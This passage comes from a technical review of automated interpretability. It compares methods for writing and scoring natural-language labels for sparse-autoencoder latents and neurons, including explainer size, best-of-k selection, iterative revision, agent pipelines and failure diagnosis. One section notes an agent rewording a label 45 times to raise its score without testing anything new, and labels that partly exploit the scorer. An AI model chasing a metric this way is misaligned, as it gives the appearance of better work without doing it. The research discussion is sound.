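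The formula ignores everything that later layers do to the latent's contribution, so it should work best near the end of the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that labels based on promoted tokens described a latent's effects better in later layers. They also tried a more direct method, in which they ran 32 short prompts through the model, fixed the latent at a high value, and recorded which tokens' logits changed most.

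Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write labels from activating contexts, from promoted tokens and from these measured changes, then tested how well each label described the unit's inputs and outputs. For the input test, another model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. For the output test, they amplified the unit while the subject model wrote text. A judge given only the label then had to pick out that text from among three sets, the other two written with different units amplified. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

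Labels from contexts did better on the input test and labels from output evidence did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually did best on both. For Gemma latents, the combination beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points. The exception was a set of neuron labels from Choi and colleagues, which came first on the input test but had already been selected for how well they predicted activations.

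The two kinds of evidence can also complement each other. One unit fires mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model mention war. Together, these findings suggest that the unit represents phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma latents and found that the two labels were similar in 41% of pairs and unrelated in 13%. In 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. They included only pairs in which both labels had passed both tests, so the labels would probably agree less often in a random sample of latents.

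Promoted tokens can be used to label even latents that never fired in the recording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts based on their output evidence. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from SAEs on the residual stream (the running vector that passes from layer to layer), but only 9% of those from SAEs on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the beginning marker. Activation on such a prompt shows that the latent can fire, but is weak evidence about what it does in ordinary text.

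Output evidence is a poor substitute for contexts if the label is meant to predict where a unit fires. Puri and colleagues skipped the explainer and used the ten most promoted tokens as the whole description. These descriptions scored 0.38 on clarity, against 0.57 for labels written from contexts. They did best on faithfulness, which measures how far changing the unit's activation can make the model write about the described concept, scoring 0.29 against 0.21 for the labels from contexts. Paulo and colleagues found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe, so output evidence may be most useful for units that the usual labels describe poorly.

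A combined label should make clear which half describes the input and which describes the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best output scores by writing a separate label from each source and joining them. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once was generally better for the input test. Having a model merge the finished labels into one summary did worse on both tests. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) keeps separate input and output labels and adds a third that connects them, describing the latent as a mapping from certain text to certain effects.

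### How large the explainer should be

Paulo and colleagues gave the same task to three models and a person. The medians were:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved every score, but switching from the 70-billion-parameter model to Claude changed little. The comparison was not quite fair to Claude, because Paulo and colleagues had developed their prompt with Llama. They acknowledge that a prompt tuned for Claude might have produced better labels.

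Puri and colleagues tested a wider range of explainers on Gemma latents:

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Scores improve by far the most when the explainer grows from 1 to 3 billion parameters. Above 8 billion, responsiveness and purity improve slowly and clarity somewhat faster, probably because clarity depends more on details that a weaker explainer tends to leave out. Replacing Llama 70B with GPT-4o raised clarity by 0.07, about as much as adding twenty worked examples to a prompt that had none.

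These averages are a poor guide to single latents. van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same latents with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini and kept the scorer fixed. The mean detection scores were similar, but the latents ranked as most interpretable differed substantially between the two explainers. Drawing new contexts made the scores even less consistent than changing the explainer did. The share of variation in detection scores that came from stable differences between latents was 0.75 and 0.85 on their two subject models when the explainer changed, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when the sample of contexts changed. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from labelling each latent from several samples than from paying for a better explainer.

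Two explainer models can describe the same latent very differently. For one latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The context displayed for both is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini apparently based its explanation on the letters, while GPT-4.1 nano used the subject matter. Gemini's explanation is more likely to be right because the latent is in such an early layer.

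### Comparisons with human labellers

In Paulo and colleagues' table, the human's explanations score about as well as those of the two larger models on fuzzing and detection, and clearly better on simulation. The human labelled only 100 latents, so a difference of 0.01 in a median is not meaningful, but the lead of 0.07 on simulation is too large to be noise. The middle half of the simulation scores ran from 0.32 to 0.39 for the human and from 0.28 to 0.32 for Llama 70B. Perhaps the human was better at stating exactly where in a phrase the latent fires.

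Choi and colleagues reported the opposite result for Llama neurons. On 100 neurons, their automated labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. The expert, one of the paper's authors, was chosen for writing the highest-scoring labels among four people and could check drafts against the scorer. When an ordinary Llama 70B model was the scorer, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.38 and 0.34.

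However, the human wrote about 3 candidate labels per neuron and the machine wrote 25, and only the candidate with the best validation score counted for each. That alone could explain the machine's 0.06 lead. If the scores of one neuron's candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of 3 is on average $0.85s$ above the mean and the best of 25 is $1.97s$ above it. The difference is $1.12s$, so an $s$ of about 0.054 would produce the lead even if the machine's typical label were no better than the human's. Candidates can vary far more than that, and the five published for the "ab" neuron ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. The calculation is only rough because the human improved each draft from the last instead of making independent attempts.

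Labels that a reader would consider equivalent can also get different scores. For a neuron that fires on reinforcement learning, the machine wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with a few examples, and the human wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning" with a longer list. The machine's label scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74, a larger gap than the average between machine and human labels.

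In both studies, automated labels were about as good as those of a person who spent a few minutes on each unit (3.6 minutes per neuron in Choi and colleagues' study). Neither study shows how the models would compare with someone who spent an hour on a unit, wrote test sentences and ran them through the subject model.

### Explainers in use in 2026

Researchers still often use explainers that are well behind the strongest models available. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, both about two years old. Each model wrote labels and tested the other's, so neither judged labels in its own wording. In July, van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.

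The scores rose little between Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is a reasonable saving for ordinary latents, though less clearly so for hard ones. The published comparisons include no models newer than 2024, and most use random non-activating contexts, so a much stronger explainer could write more precise labels without visibly raising the scores.

Training a small model for the task is another way to save. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own best labels and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. The Llama model slightly outscored the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Such an explainer may also learn the weaknesses of the score used to choose its training labels. When Puri and colleagues relabelled a sample of the same neurons with an ordinary prompted model, clarity fell slightly but responsiveness and purity rose significantly. They attributed the difference to the fine-tuning,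 which had favoured labels with high simulation scores.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains latents without using any contexts. It inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model's internal vectors and trains the layers after that point to write the explanation. The trained model can explain latents it has not seen before, including latents from separately trained SAEs, and with a small adapter it also works on other subject models. This method needs recorded activations only to check a label against real text.

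## Generating several explanations and revising them

An explainer can write an excellent label for a unit with one prompt and a useless label with a slightly different prompt. Researchers can therefore generate many labels and keep the one that best predicts the unit's activations, or test a label on new text and rewrite it if it does poorly. Choosing the best of several labels reliably raises scores, but the gains shrink quickly as more labels are added. Repeated rewriting takes far more work per unit, and the evidence that it helps is mixed.

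### Best-of-k selection

Choi and colleagues used the following procedure for each side of a neuron, positive or negative:

1. Draw between 10 and 20 contexts from the neuron's top-activating training contexts.
2. Draw one worked example from the 19 neuron puzzles.
3. Ask the explainer for an explanation.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $k$ explanations, $h_1, \ldots, h_k$.
5. Have the scorer use each explanation to predict activations on 25 validation contexts (the 20 strongest and 5 random ones), and compute its simulation score $r(h_j)$.
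6. Keep $h^* = \arg\max_j r(h_j)$.

Varying the prompt makes the explainer less likely to repeat one mistake $k$ times.

The "ab" neuron from earlier sections, neuron 8883 in layer 31, shows how much candidates can differ. These are its five published candidates, some of them shortened:

| Candidate explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Specific delimited terms | 0.04 |
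| Stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The fourth candidate is close to the right answer, since it is about letters instead of meanings, but only the fifth identifies the fragment. Someone who generated only one label would have had a four in five chance of getting a bad one. One random pick from the five scores 0.25 on average. The better of two random picks averages 0.45, the best of three 0.61 and the best of four 0.74.

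Scoring the candidates takes many more runs than writing them. With $k = 25$, the explainer writes 25 explanations for each side of each neuron, but the scorer processes 625 pairs of explanation and context. Choi and colleagues found that a prompted scorer was too slow because it had to be a large model and needed a long prompt. They instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict all of a context's activations directly from the explanation and the plain text.

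### Diminishing returns

Choi and colleagues measured the average score of the winning label on 2,000 random neurons, with an ordinary GPT-4o mini as the explainer. The average followed a power law that levels off at a ceiling, which we can write as

$$S(k) = S_\infty - a\,k^{-b},$$

where $S_\infty$ is the ceiling and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. They fitted the curve to values of $k$ up to 25, and it correctly predicted the averages from 26 to 50. A researcher can therefore measure the first 25 samples on a few neurons and estimate what another 25 would add before paying for them on every neuron.

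Each doubling of $k$ multiplies the distance to the ceiling by $2^{-b}$, and most of the improvement comes from the first few samples. If $b$ were 0.5, halving the distance would take four times as many samples.

A simple model could explain the shape of this curve. Suppose that each draw has a probability $p$ of producing a good label for a given neuron. The chance that $k$ draws all fail is $(1-p)^k$. For a neuron with $p = 0.2$, that chance is 11% after 10 draws and 0.4% after 25. For one with $p = 0.01$, it is still 78% after 25 draws. If the density of neurons near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate is proportional to

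$$\int_0^1 p^{\,b-1}(1-p)^k\,dp \;\approx\; \Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

which is a power law, although the failure rate for every individual neuron falls exponentially. On this account, later samples are mostly wasted on neurons that already have a good label. It would be cheaper to stop early on those and spend the remaining samples on neurons whose best score is still low.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own winning labels. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned model reached a score that the original would need about 150 samples to match.

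### How much of the gain is luck

The winning label's validation score is too high on average, because a candidate can win partly by happening to suit those 25 contexts. Choi and colleagues checked this by rescoring the winners for 100 random neurons on the test contexts. With $k = 25$, the two scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average, and the test score was often slightly lower.

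A rough calculation shows how much of a gap this size could be due to noise. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the choice of validation contexts adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.112$. If they are normally distributed, the best of 25 scores is on average 1.97 standard deviations, or 0.22, above the mean. Noise accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it contributes about 0.04 of that lead, and true quality contributes the other 0.18. With 100 candidates, the contribution from noise would rise only to about 0.06.

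Testing on new contexts doesn't protect against a flaw in the scorer, because both tests use the same scorer. Choi and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned scorer may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't understand. Selection would then favour labels that use such wording. Scoring the selected labels with a different model would partly reveal this problem.

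Selection is also limited to the labels the explainer wrote. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", all 25 candidates might be "the word *stop*", and the five random contexts in the selection test would be unlikely to show that this label is too broad.

### Revising a label with counterexamples

To correct such labels, Bills and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, ran them through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. For the "stop" latent, for instance, the activations would show that "won't stop" activates it and "please stop" does not. OpenAI reported in its announcement that revision increased the scores, but did not say by how much.

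Revision is better suited to labels that are too broad than to labels that are too narrow. To test whether a label is too broad, the explainer only has to write varied texts that fit it and see which ones fail to activate the unit. To test whether it is too narrow, the explainer has to find texts that activate the unit but don't fit the label, and it has far more texts to choose from. Invented sentences also tend to be short, so a unit that depends on something several paragraphs earlier might not activate on any of them, even if the label is right.

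Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search existing text for counterexamples instead of inventing them. They select non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They also change the explainer so that it writes each explanation as structured components, which suits latents with more than one use, and refines explanations iteratively in a tree. The tree can keep several revisions of the same label open at once, so one bad revision doesn't affect the others.

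Ma and colleagues found that the structured format and the tree improved the explanations, and that testing on similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods. This harder test may be the most useful part for someone who makes only one call per unit, because it can also help them choose among ordinary candidates.

Some methods revise a label without showing the explainer any counterexamples. In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o receives only the earlier explanations and their simulation scores. It writes eight new explanations per round for up to five rounds, and the program keeps the best. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 for Llama neurons, 0.06 to 0.10 for Gemma neurons and 0.10 for Qwen neurons. In a sample of 20 Llama neurons, scores had nearly stopped improving by the fifth round.

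It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from revision. Five rounds of eight produce 40 new candidates, while the comparison uses one representative explanation for each of a neuron's meanings. Drawing 40 more explanations from the original prompt would have raised the score too. The reported scores also come from the same kind of validation test used to select the winning explanations. If the resulting bias is similar to the 0.04 that Choi and colleagues measured, it could account for most of the gain on the Llama neurons.

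### One call compared with thirteen

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compared repeated testing with single-pass labelling more directly. Their system, InterpAgent, starts from a label written in one call. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the subject model. It then computes seven measures of the label's quality, identifies those on which the label scored worst, and proposes a revision. After four rounds, it ranks all five labels by their average position on the seven measures.

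| Explainer | Latents | Original label ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement "consistently outperforms the one-shot baseline". But each original label competes with four revisions, so if revisions were only as good as the originals, one of them would still come first 80% of the time. The result for Gemini is almost exactly 80%, and for Claude the original won 10 times out of 60, when we would expect 12.

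With GPT-4o mini, the original explanation won nearly twice as often as it would have by chance, so it was apparently better than a typical revision. In the larger GPT-4o mini run, with 1,500 latents, the original won 39% of the time and no single round of revision won more than 18%.

The 80% figure may be too demanding, because the four revisions probably resemble one another more than they resemble the original. If the revisions were identical to one another and only as good as the original, they would win just 50% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude could therefore include a real improvement. Testing this would require ranking only the final revision against the original, or giving the single-pass method five attempts as well.

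The fuzzing test, one of the seven measures, is also questionable. A program marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and prompts a model to judge whether they are responsible for the activation. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so a label scores higher when the model says "yes" to randomly chosen tokens.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost on 26 latents, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer:

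| | Single pass | InterpAgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per latent | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Tokens per latent | 727 | 16,867 | 23 |
| Seconds per latent | 7.4 | 176.3 | 24 |
| Dollars per latent | 0.0002 | 0.0061 | 34 |

For the price of one revised label, one could generate 34 single-pass labels, though scoring them would cost extra.

The main benefits Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list are tests on real activations, a record of the labels tried, and a warning when a latent seems to have several meanings. In one of their examples, the single-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting, but texts written to fit it activated the latent no more than control texts did. The best revision described informal French, particularly in discussions of technology, and activations on its two sets of texts differed by 2.5 standard deviations.

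The original label had missed that the texts were in French, so this is a substantial correction. But this example also shows how noisy a test with two dozen texts can be. The third revision means nearly the same thing as the best one, yet the texts written to fit it activated the latent 0.7 standard deviations less than the controls did. All four revisions also keep the original label's reference to technology. Informal French texts about cooking would test whether it belongs there.

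For a second latent, all four revisions ranked below the original label, which was about medical research. The revisions added details such as hyphenated words and Spanish word forms. A label from another part of the system, "Coding snippets and equations", ranked first, but neither it nor the original was clearly better, so the system flagged the latent as having several meanings. A single call would not have revealed this. Generating several single-pass labels and finding that two unrelated ones scored well would have revealed it with less compute.

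### Where repeated testing helps most

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, found clearer gains. Their system writes several explanations from the ten contexts that most strongly activate a latent, then writes a short text to test each explanation. Depending on how strongly the text activates the latent, the system accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it or tries another text. The researchers compared the system with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, using GPT-5 for both.

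They tested the final labels in two ways. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that push the latent above half of its highest activation in the original ten contexts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out contexts with high, medium and low activations. These are averages over four layers, with 10 latents per layer:

| Subject model | Generative, single pass / SAGE | Predictive, single pass / SAGE |
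|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 / 0.40 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose in all 12 layers, roughly doubling on average. Predictive accuracy rose in 11 of them, but usually by much less. Some of this difference is expected, because SAGE accepts an explanation when text written from it activates the latent, which is almost what generative accuracy measures.

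One of the Qwen latents, which the single-pass method labeled as English negative contractions with "n't", suggests another reason. SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". A writer who had only the broad label would produce many sentences with "won't" and "don't", and most of those would not activate the latent. The broad label would still do well on the predictive test, because its held-out contexts are chosen because the latent fires in them, so nearly all contain "can't" and few distinguish the two labels.

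These more precise labels can be hard to read. SAGE's label for one Gemma latent is "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic)", followed by a ranking of vowels and a note on exceptions. SAGE also uses many more tokens, about 26,500 *per turn* with ten initial explanations, compared with InterpAgent's 17,000 for all its rounds. Starting with more explanations made little difference to predictive accuracy, which was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

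Repeated testing did not improve on Delphi's single-pass labels in *Automating interpretability with agents*. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for writing test sentences, inspecting weaker activations and scoring its own drafts. On 27 Gemma latents, its labels averaged 81.6% over detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's. Haiku's labels and Delphi's each did best on 13 latents, and labels by human experts did best on the remaining one. The repeated testing cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent.

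The transcripts show that in several runs, the model found a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. In another, it reworded a label 45 times in a row for a 2% higher score, without testing anything new. A simple remedy for the first problem is to keep every draft and choose among them at the end by testing them on contexts the model has not used.

Some improvements may also not have shown up in the scores. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%, while a human expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that careful qualifications make a label harder for the scorer to apply, so adding them can improve the label but lower its score.

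They also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result. It outperformed both Delphi and the model with tools, though they suspect it, too, partly exploited the scoring method. This approach is close to best-of-$k$ selection and is a sensible default for labelling a whole dictionary, particularly if the selection test includes non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones. Counterexamples are worth the extra calls when a conclusion depends on one latent or someone will use the label to write text that activates it.

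## Finding bad explanations and their causes

Any large batch of labels contains bad ones, whichever method produced them. A low score shows that something is wrong, but the fault may be in the label, the unit or the test, and each needs a different fix. Checking the test first makes sense because a faulty test makes every later diagnosis unreliable.

### Two controls for a whole batch

Paulo and colleagues ran two controls that suit any batch. For the shuffled-label control, a program scores each latent using another latent's label, chosen at random. For the random-SAE control, the researcher runs the whole procedure, from recording to scoring, on an SAE that still has its random starting weights. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

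| Latents and labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, its own labels | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Random SAE, its own labels | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random labels | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

If shuffled labels score well above 0.5, the scorer can pass the test without a relevant label and must be using some other cue, such as the number of marks in the fuzzing tests that Chen examined. A median score of 0.51 for shuffled labels rules this out.

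The random SAE addresses the BERT study's concern that an explainer can find a theme in the contexts of any direction. The increase from 0.51 to 0.55 suggests that this happens a little. The much larger increase to 0.76 must come from training the SAE.

The random SAE also gives a sensible cut-off for fuzzing scores. Three quarters of its latents scored below 0.60, while three quarters of the trained latents scored above 0.67. A hundred latents per control are enough to set it, since the standard error of each median is about 0.01 at that sample size.

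Neither control can detect labels that are too broad, because both use random non-activating contexts. For example, the label "the word *stop*" would pass as easily as before.

### How repeatable one latent's score is

The controls describe a batch, but finding bad labels means relying on the scores of single latents. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how repeatable those are. They took latents from SAEs on two subject models, layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with roughly 100 to 270 latents in each comparison. They then changed one choice at a time:

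- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Sample:** five random draws of 10 contexts from each latent's 100 strongest.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.
- **SAE type:** three designs trained on the same model.

For Pythia, the table shows the range of average scores and, in brackets, the share of variance that the study attributes to each choice.

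| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.57 to 0.71 (38%) | 0.66 to 0.69 (60%) | 0.53 to 0.57 (48%) |
| Sample | −0.12 to 0.52 (50%) | 0.61 to 0.63 (20%) | 0.53 to 0.54 (11%) |
| Explainer | 0.74 to 0.75 (5%) | 0.64 (11%) | 0.55 to 0.56 (11%) |
| Wording | 0.63 to 0.67 (4%) | 0.66 to 0.67 (8%) | 0.56 to 0.57 (29%) |
| SAE type | 0.60 to 0.76 (2%) | 0.66 to 0.68 (1%) | 0.55 (0%) |

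Apertus gave similar results, except that wording accounted for 57% of the variance in fuzzing and SAE type for 15% of the variance in detection.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices matter more than the design of the SAE, but their variance percentages probably overstate the difference. SAE type accounts for 2% of the variance and corpus for 38%, yet changing the SAE type moved the average simulation score by 0.15, slightly more than changing the corpus did. The likely reason is that latents from different SAEs can't be paired, so changing the SAE adds to the variance only by shifting the averages, while changing the corpus adds to it whenever an individual latent's score changes.

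The tests were also very small, with only 10 activating and 10 random contexts behind each detection score. With an average score of 0.61, chance alone would spread the scores by about 0.065 (one standard deviation). The observed spread across latents was 0.05 to 0.06, so it isn't surprising that a new sample reshuffled the ranking. Paulo and colleagues used 100 contexts of each kind, which gives a chance error of at most 0.035, and their latents' scores had a spread of about 0.16.

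The effect of sampling on simulation scores looks partly like an artefact. The averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The two models have different latents, so independent draws should not rise and fall together. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same ranks from every latent's list. The published prompt for this score also specifies one number per text, whereas the usual simulation score needs one per token.

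Average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, no better than those Paulo and colleagues got from a random SAE. A test that barely separates good labels from bad ones will rank latents almost arbitrarily, no matter what one changes.

The study's warning still applies to anyone who selects individual latents based on a small test. For one Pythia latent, five samples led to nearly identical labels about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. Checking that an explainer keeps writing the same label therefore doesn't replace scoring it again. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on several samples. They would distrust the scores if stable differences between latents account for less than half of the variance, or if the top-ranked latents overlap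 less than twice as often as expected by chance.

### Reading disagreements between scores

Once the scores are reasonably repeatable, a disagreement between two of them can indicate what is wrong with the explanation. Disagreements are common. Across 800 Gemma labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation.

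Their clearest case is the earlier latent whose label was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. That label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The latent fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Without the marks, the scorer rejected such sentences and accepted others that don't activate the latent, including one in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". A score below 0.5 means that the label slightly misled the scorer.

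A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label identifies the right tokens but is too vague about where they occur. In both activating sentences that Paulo and colleagues quote, "is" follows "this", a pattern the label doesn't mention. One could test whether this pattern matters by giving the explainer some sentences in which "is" follows another word and the latent doesn't activate.

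Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, interpret the reverse pattern, high detection with low fuzzing, as a sign that the label captures the general context but not which tokens are active. Paulo and colleagues report a related but extreme case, in which a label about verbs and other words of movement scored 0.74 on embedding similarity and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mention movement, but given a passage containing "three months to close down", the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and a later "to", and missed the real activation.

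A third latent fires inside web addresses. Its label, about URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked URLs from marked words elsewhere, but in simulation it had to identify which part of the URL was active. Fuzzing could detect this fault if some of the misleading marks were on inactive parts of the same URLs.

### Five common failures

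Other failures need further tests. The table lists five, with the sign that usually gives each one away.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops as activations weaken | The explainer saw only the strongest contexts | Relabel from the whole range, or state the activation level above which the label holds |
| The label accepts much of the random text | The explainer found no clear pattern | Show stronger contexts and similar silent ones, or withhold the label |
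| Unrelated labels each predict some of the firings | The unit has several meanings | Group the contexts and label each group |
| The unit stops firing when the excerpt runs alone | The cause lies earlier in the text | Lengthen the excerpts for explainer and scorer |
| Low scores, but coherent promoted tokens | The unit is easier to describe by its effects | Write a label from output evidence |

### Labels that fit only the strongest contexts

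Computing detection accuracy separately for each tenth of the activation range can reveal these labels. An average over all contexts can hide the decline. A test limited to the top contexts can't detect it, so the narrow label for the "buffer" latent could have passed such a test.

The 2023 audit *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, shows how much a high score can conceal. By their count, about 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The auditors drew 300 of them at random and built two sets of test sentences for each:

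1. To find activations that the explanation wrongly predicts, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron fired on them.
2. To find activations that it fails to predict, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation.

They removed invalid and ambiguous sentences, and used a program to check explanations about spelling. Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones carried some information. Still, these were the best-scoring explanations, and more than a third of the activations they predicted didn't occur, while half of the actual activations went unpredicted. Within this group, the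 original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.82.

The audit counted any positive activation as firing, so it tested explanations on weak activations that GPT-4 had not been shown. This probably explains some of the low recall, but it can't explain the low precision, because a lenient threshold makes a predicted activation easier to confirm.

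The original test missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The explanation would almost certainly get a perfect score even though its precision is only one half. The audit would find the error easily, because about half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001".

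Later methods changed much of what the audit criticised. Researchers now mostly label SAE latents instead of neurons, and many also show the explainer weaker activations. Detection tests weight activating and non-activating contexts equally. Tests on newly written sentences have become more common, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled their input test partly on the audit. Precision is still a weakness. In Han and colleagues' tests, most sentences written from single-pass labels failed to activate the latent strongly.

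### Labels that fit most text

One label reported by Paulo and colleagues covers proper and common nouns "that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which seems to include nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. These scores are poor but well within the range that a researcher might keep.

Vague labels can do considerably better than that. Most SAE latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose that a latent fires in one context in a thousand, and its label fits all of those contexts and 30% of everything else. Its balanced accuracy is

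$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.00 + 0.70) = 0.85,$$

comfortably above the median for trained latents. Its precision on ordinary text is about 0.001/0.3, or a third of one per cent. It is therefore worth recording, next to each detection score, the share of random contexts that the label accepts. Anything above a few per cent is suspicious for a sparse latent.

Some vagueness comes from the phrasing. More than 30% of the explanations in the 2023 release contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, only pizza ingredients, or both. They also find it unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron fires on question marks. A scorer and a human reader may interpret such phrases differently. Explanations about the form of words, which leave less room for interpretation, had a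 precision of 0.78 in the audit, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

A label can also describe the corpus instead of the latent. Van der Ben and colleagues list the labels that four latents received on four corpora. On GitHub code, three of the four got a label about assembly language, usually its comments. On the Pile, one of those three got a label about products and services, one about headings, and one about titles. The assembly labels had simulation scores of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.48. All three latents may respond to something in assembly code, but a label shared by three unrelated latents gives little information about any one of them. Exchanging labels within a corpus would show whether each latent's own label predicts its activations better than the other latents' labels do.

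If a vague label came from a mixed sample, as with the food latent, relabelling from the top contexts may produce a good one. If the new label also scores near the random-SAE level, it is best to leave the latent unlabelled.

### Units with several meanings

An explanation with high precision but low recall often covers only one of several meanings. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that had missed some activations and found that most of the missed activations were unrelated to the explanation but formed coherent concepts of their own. No single phrase would cover all the meanings in such cases, so it is better to sort the contexts into groups before writing any explanations.

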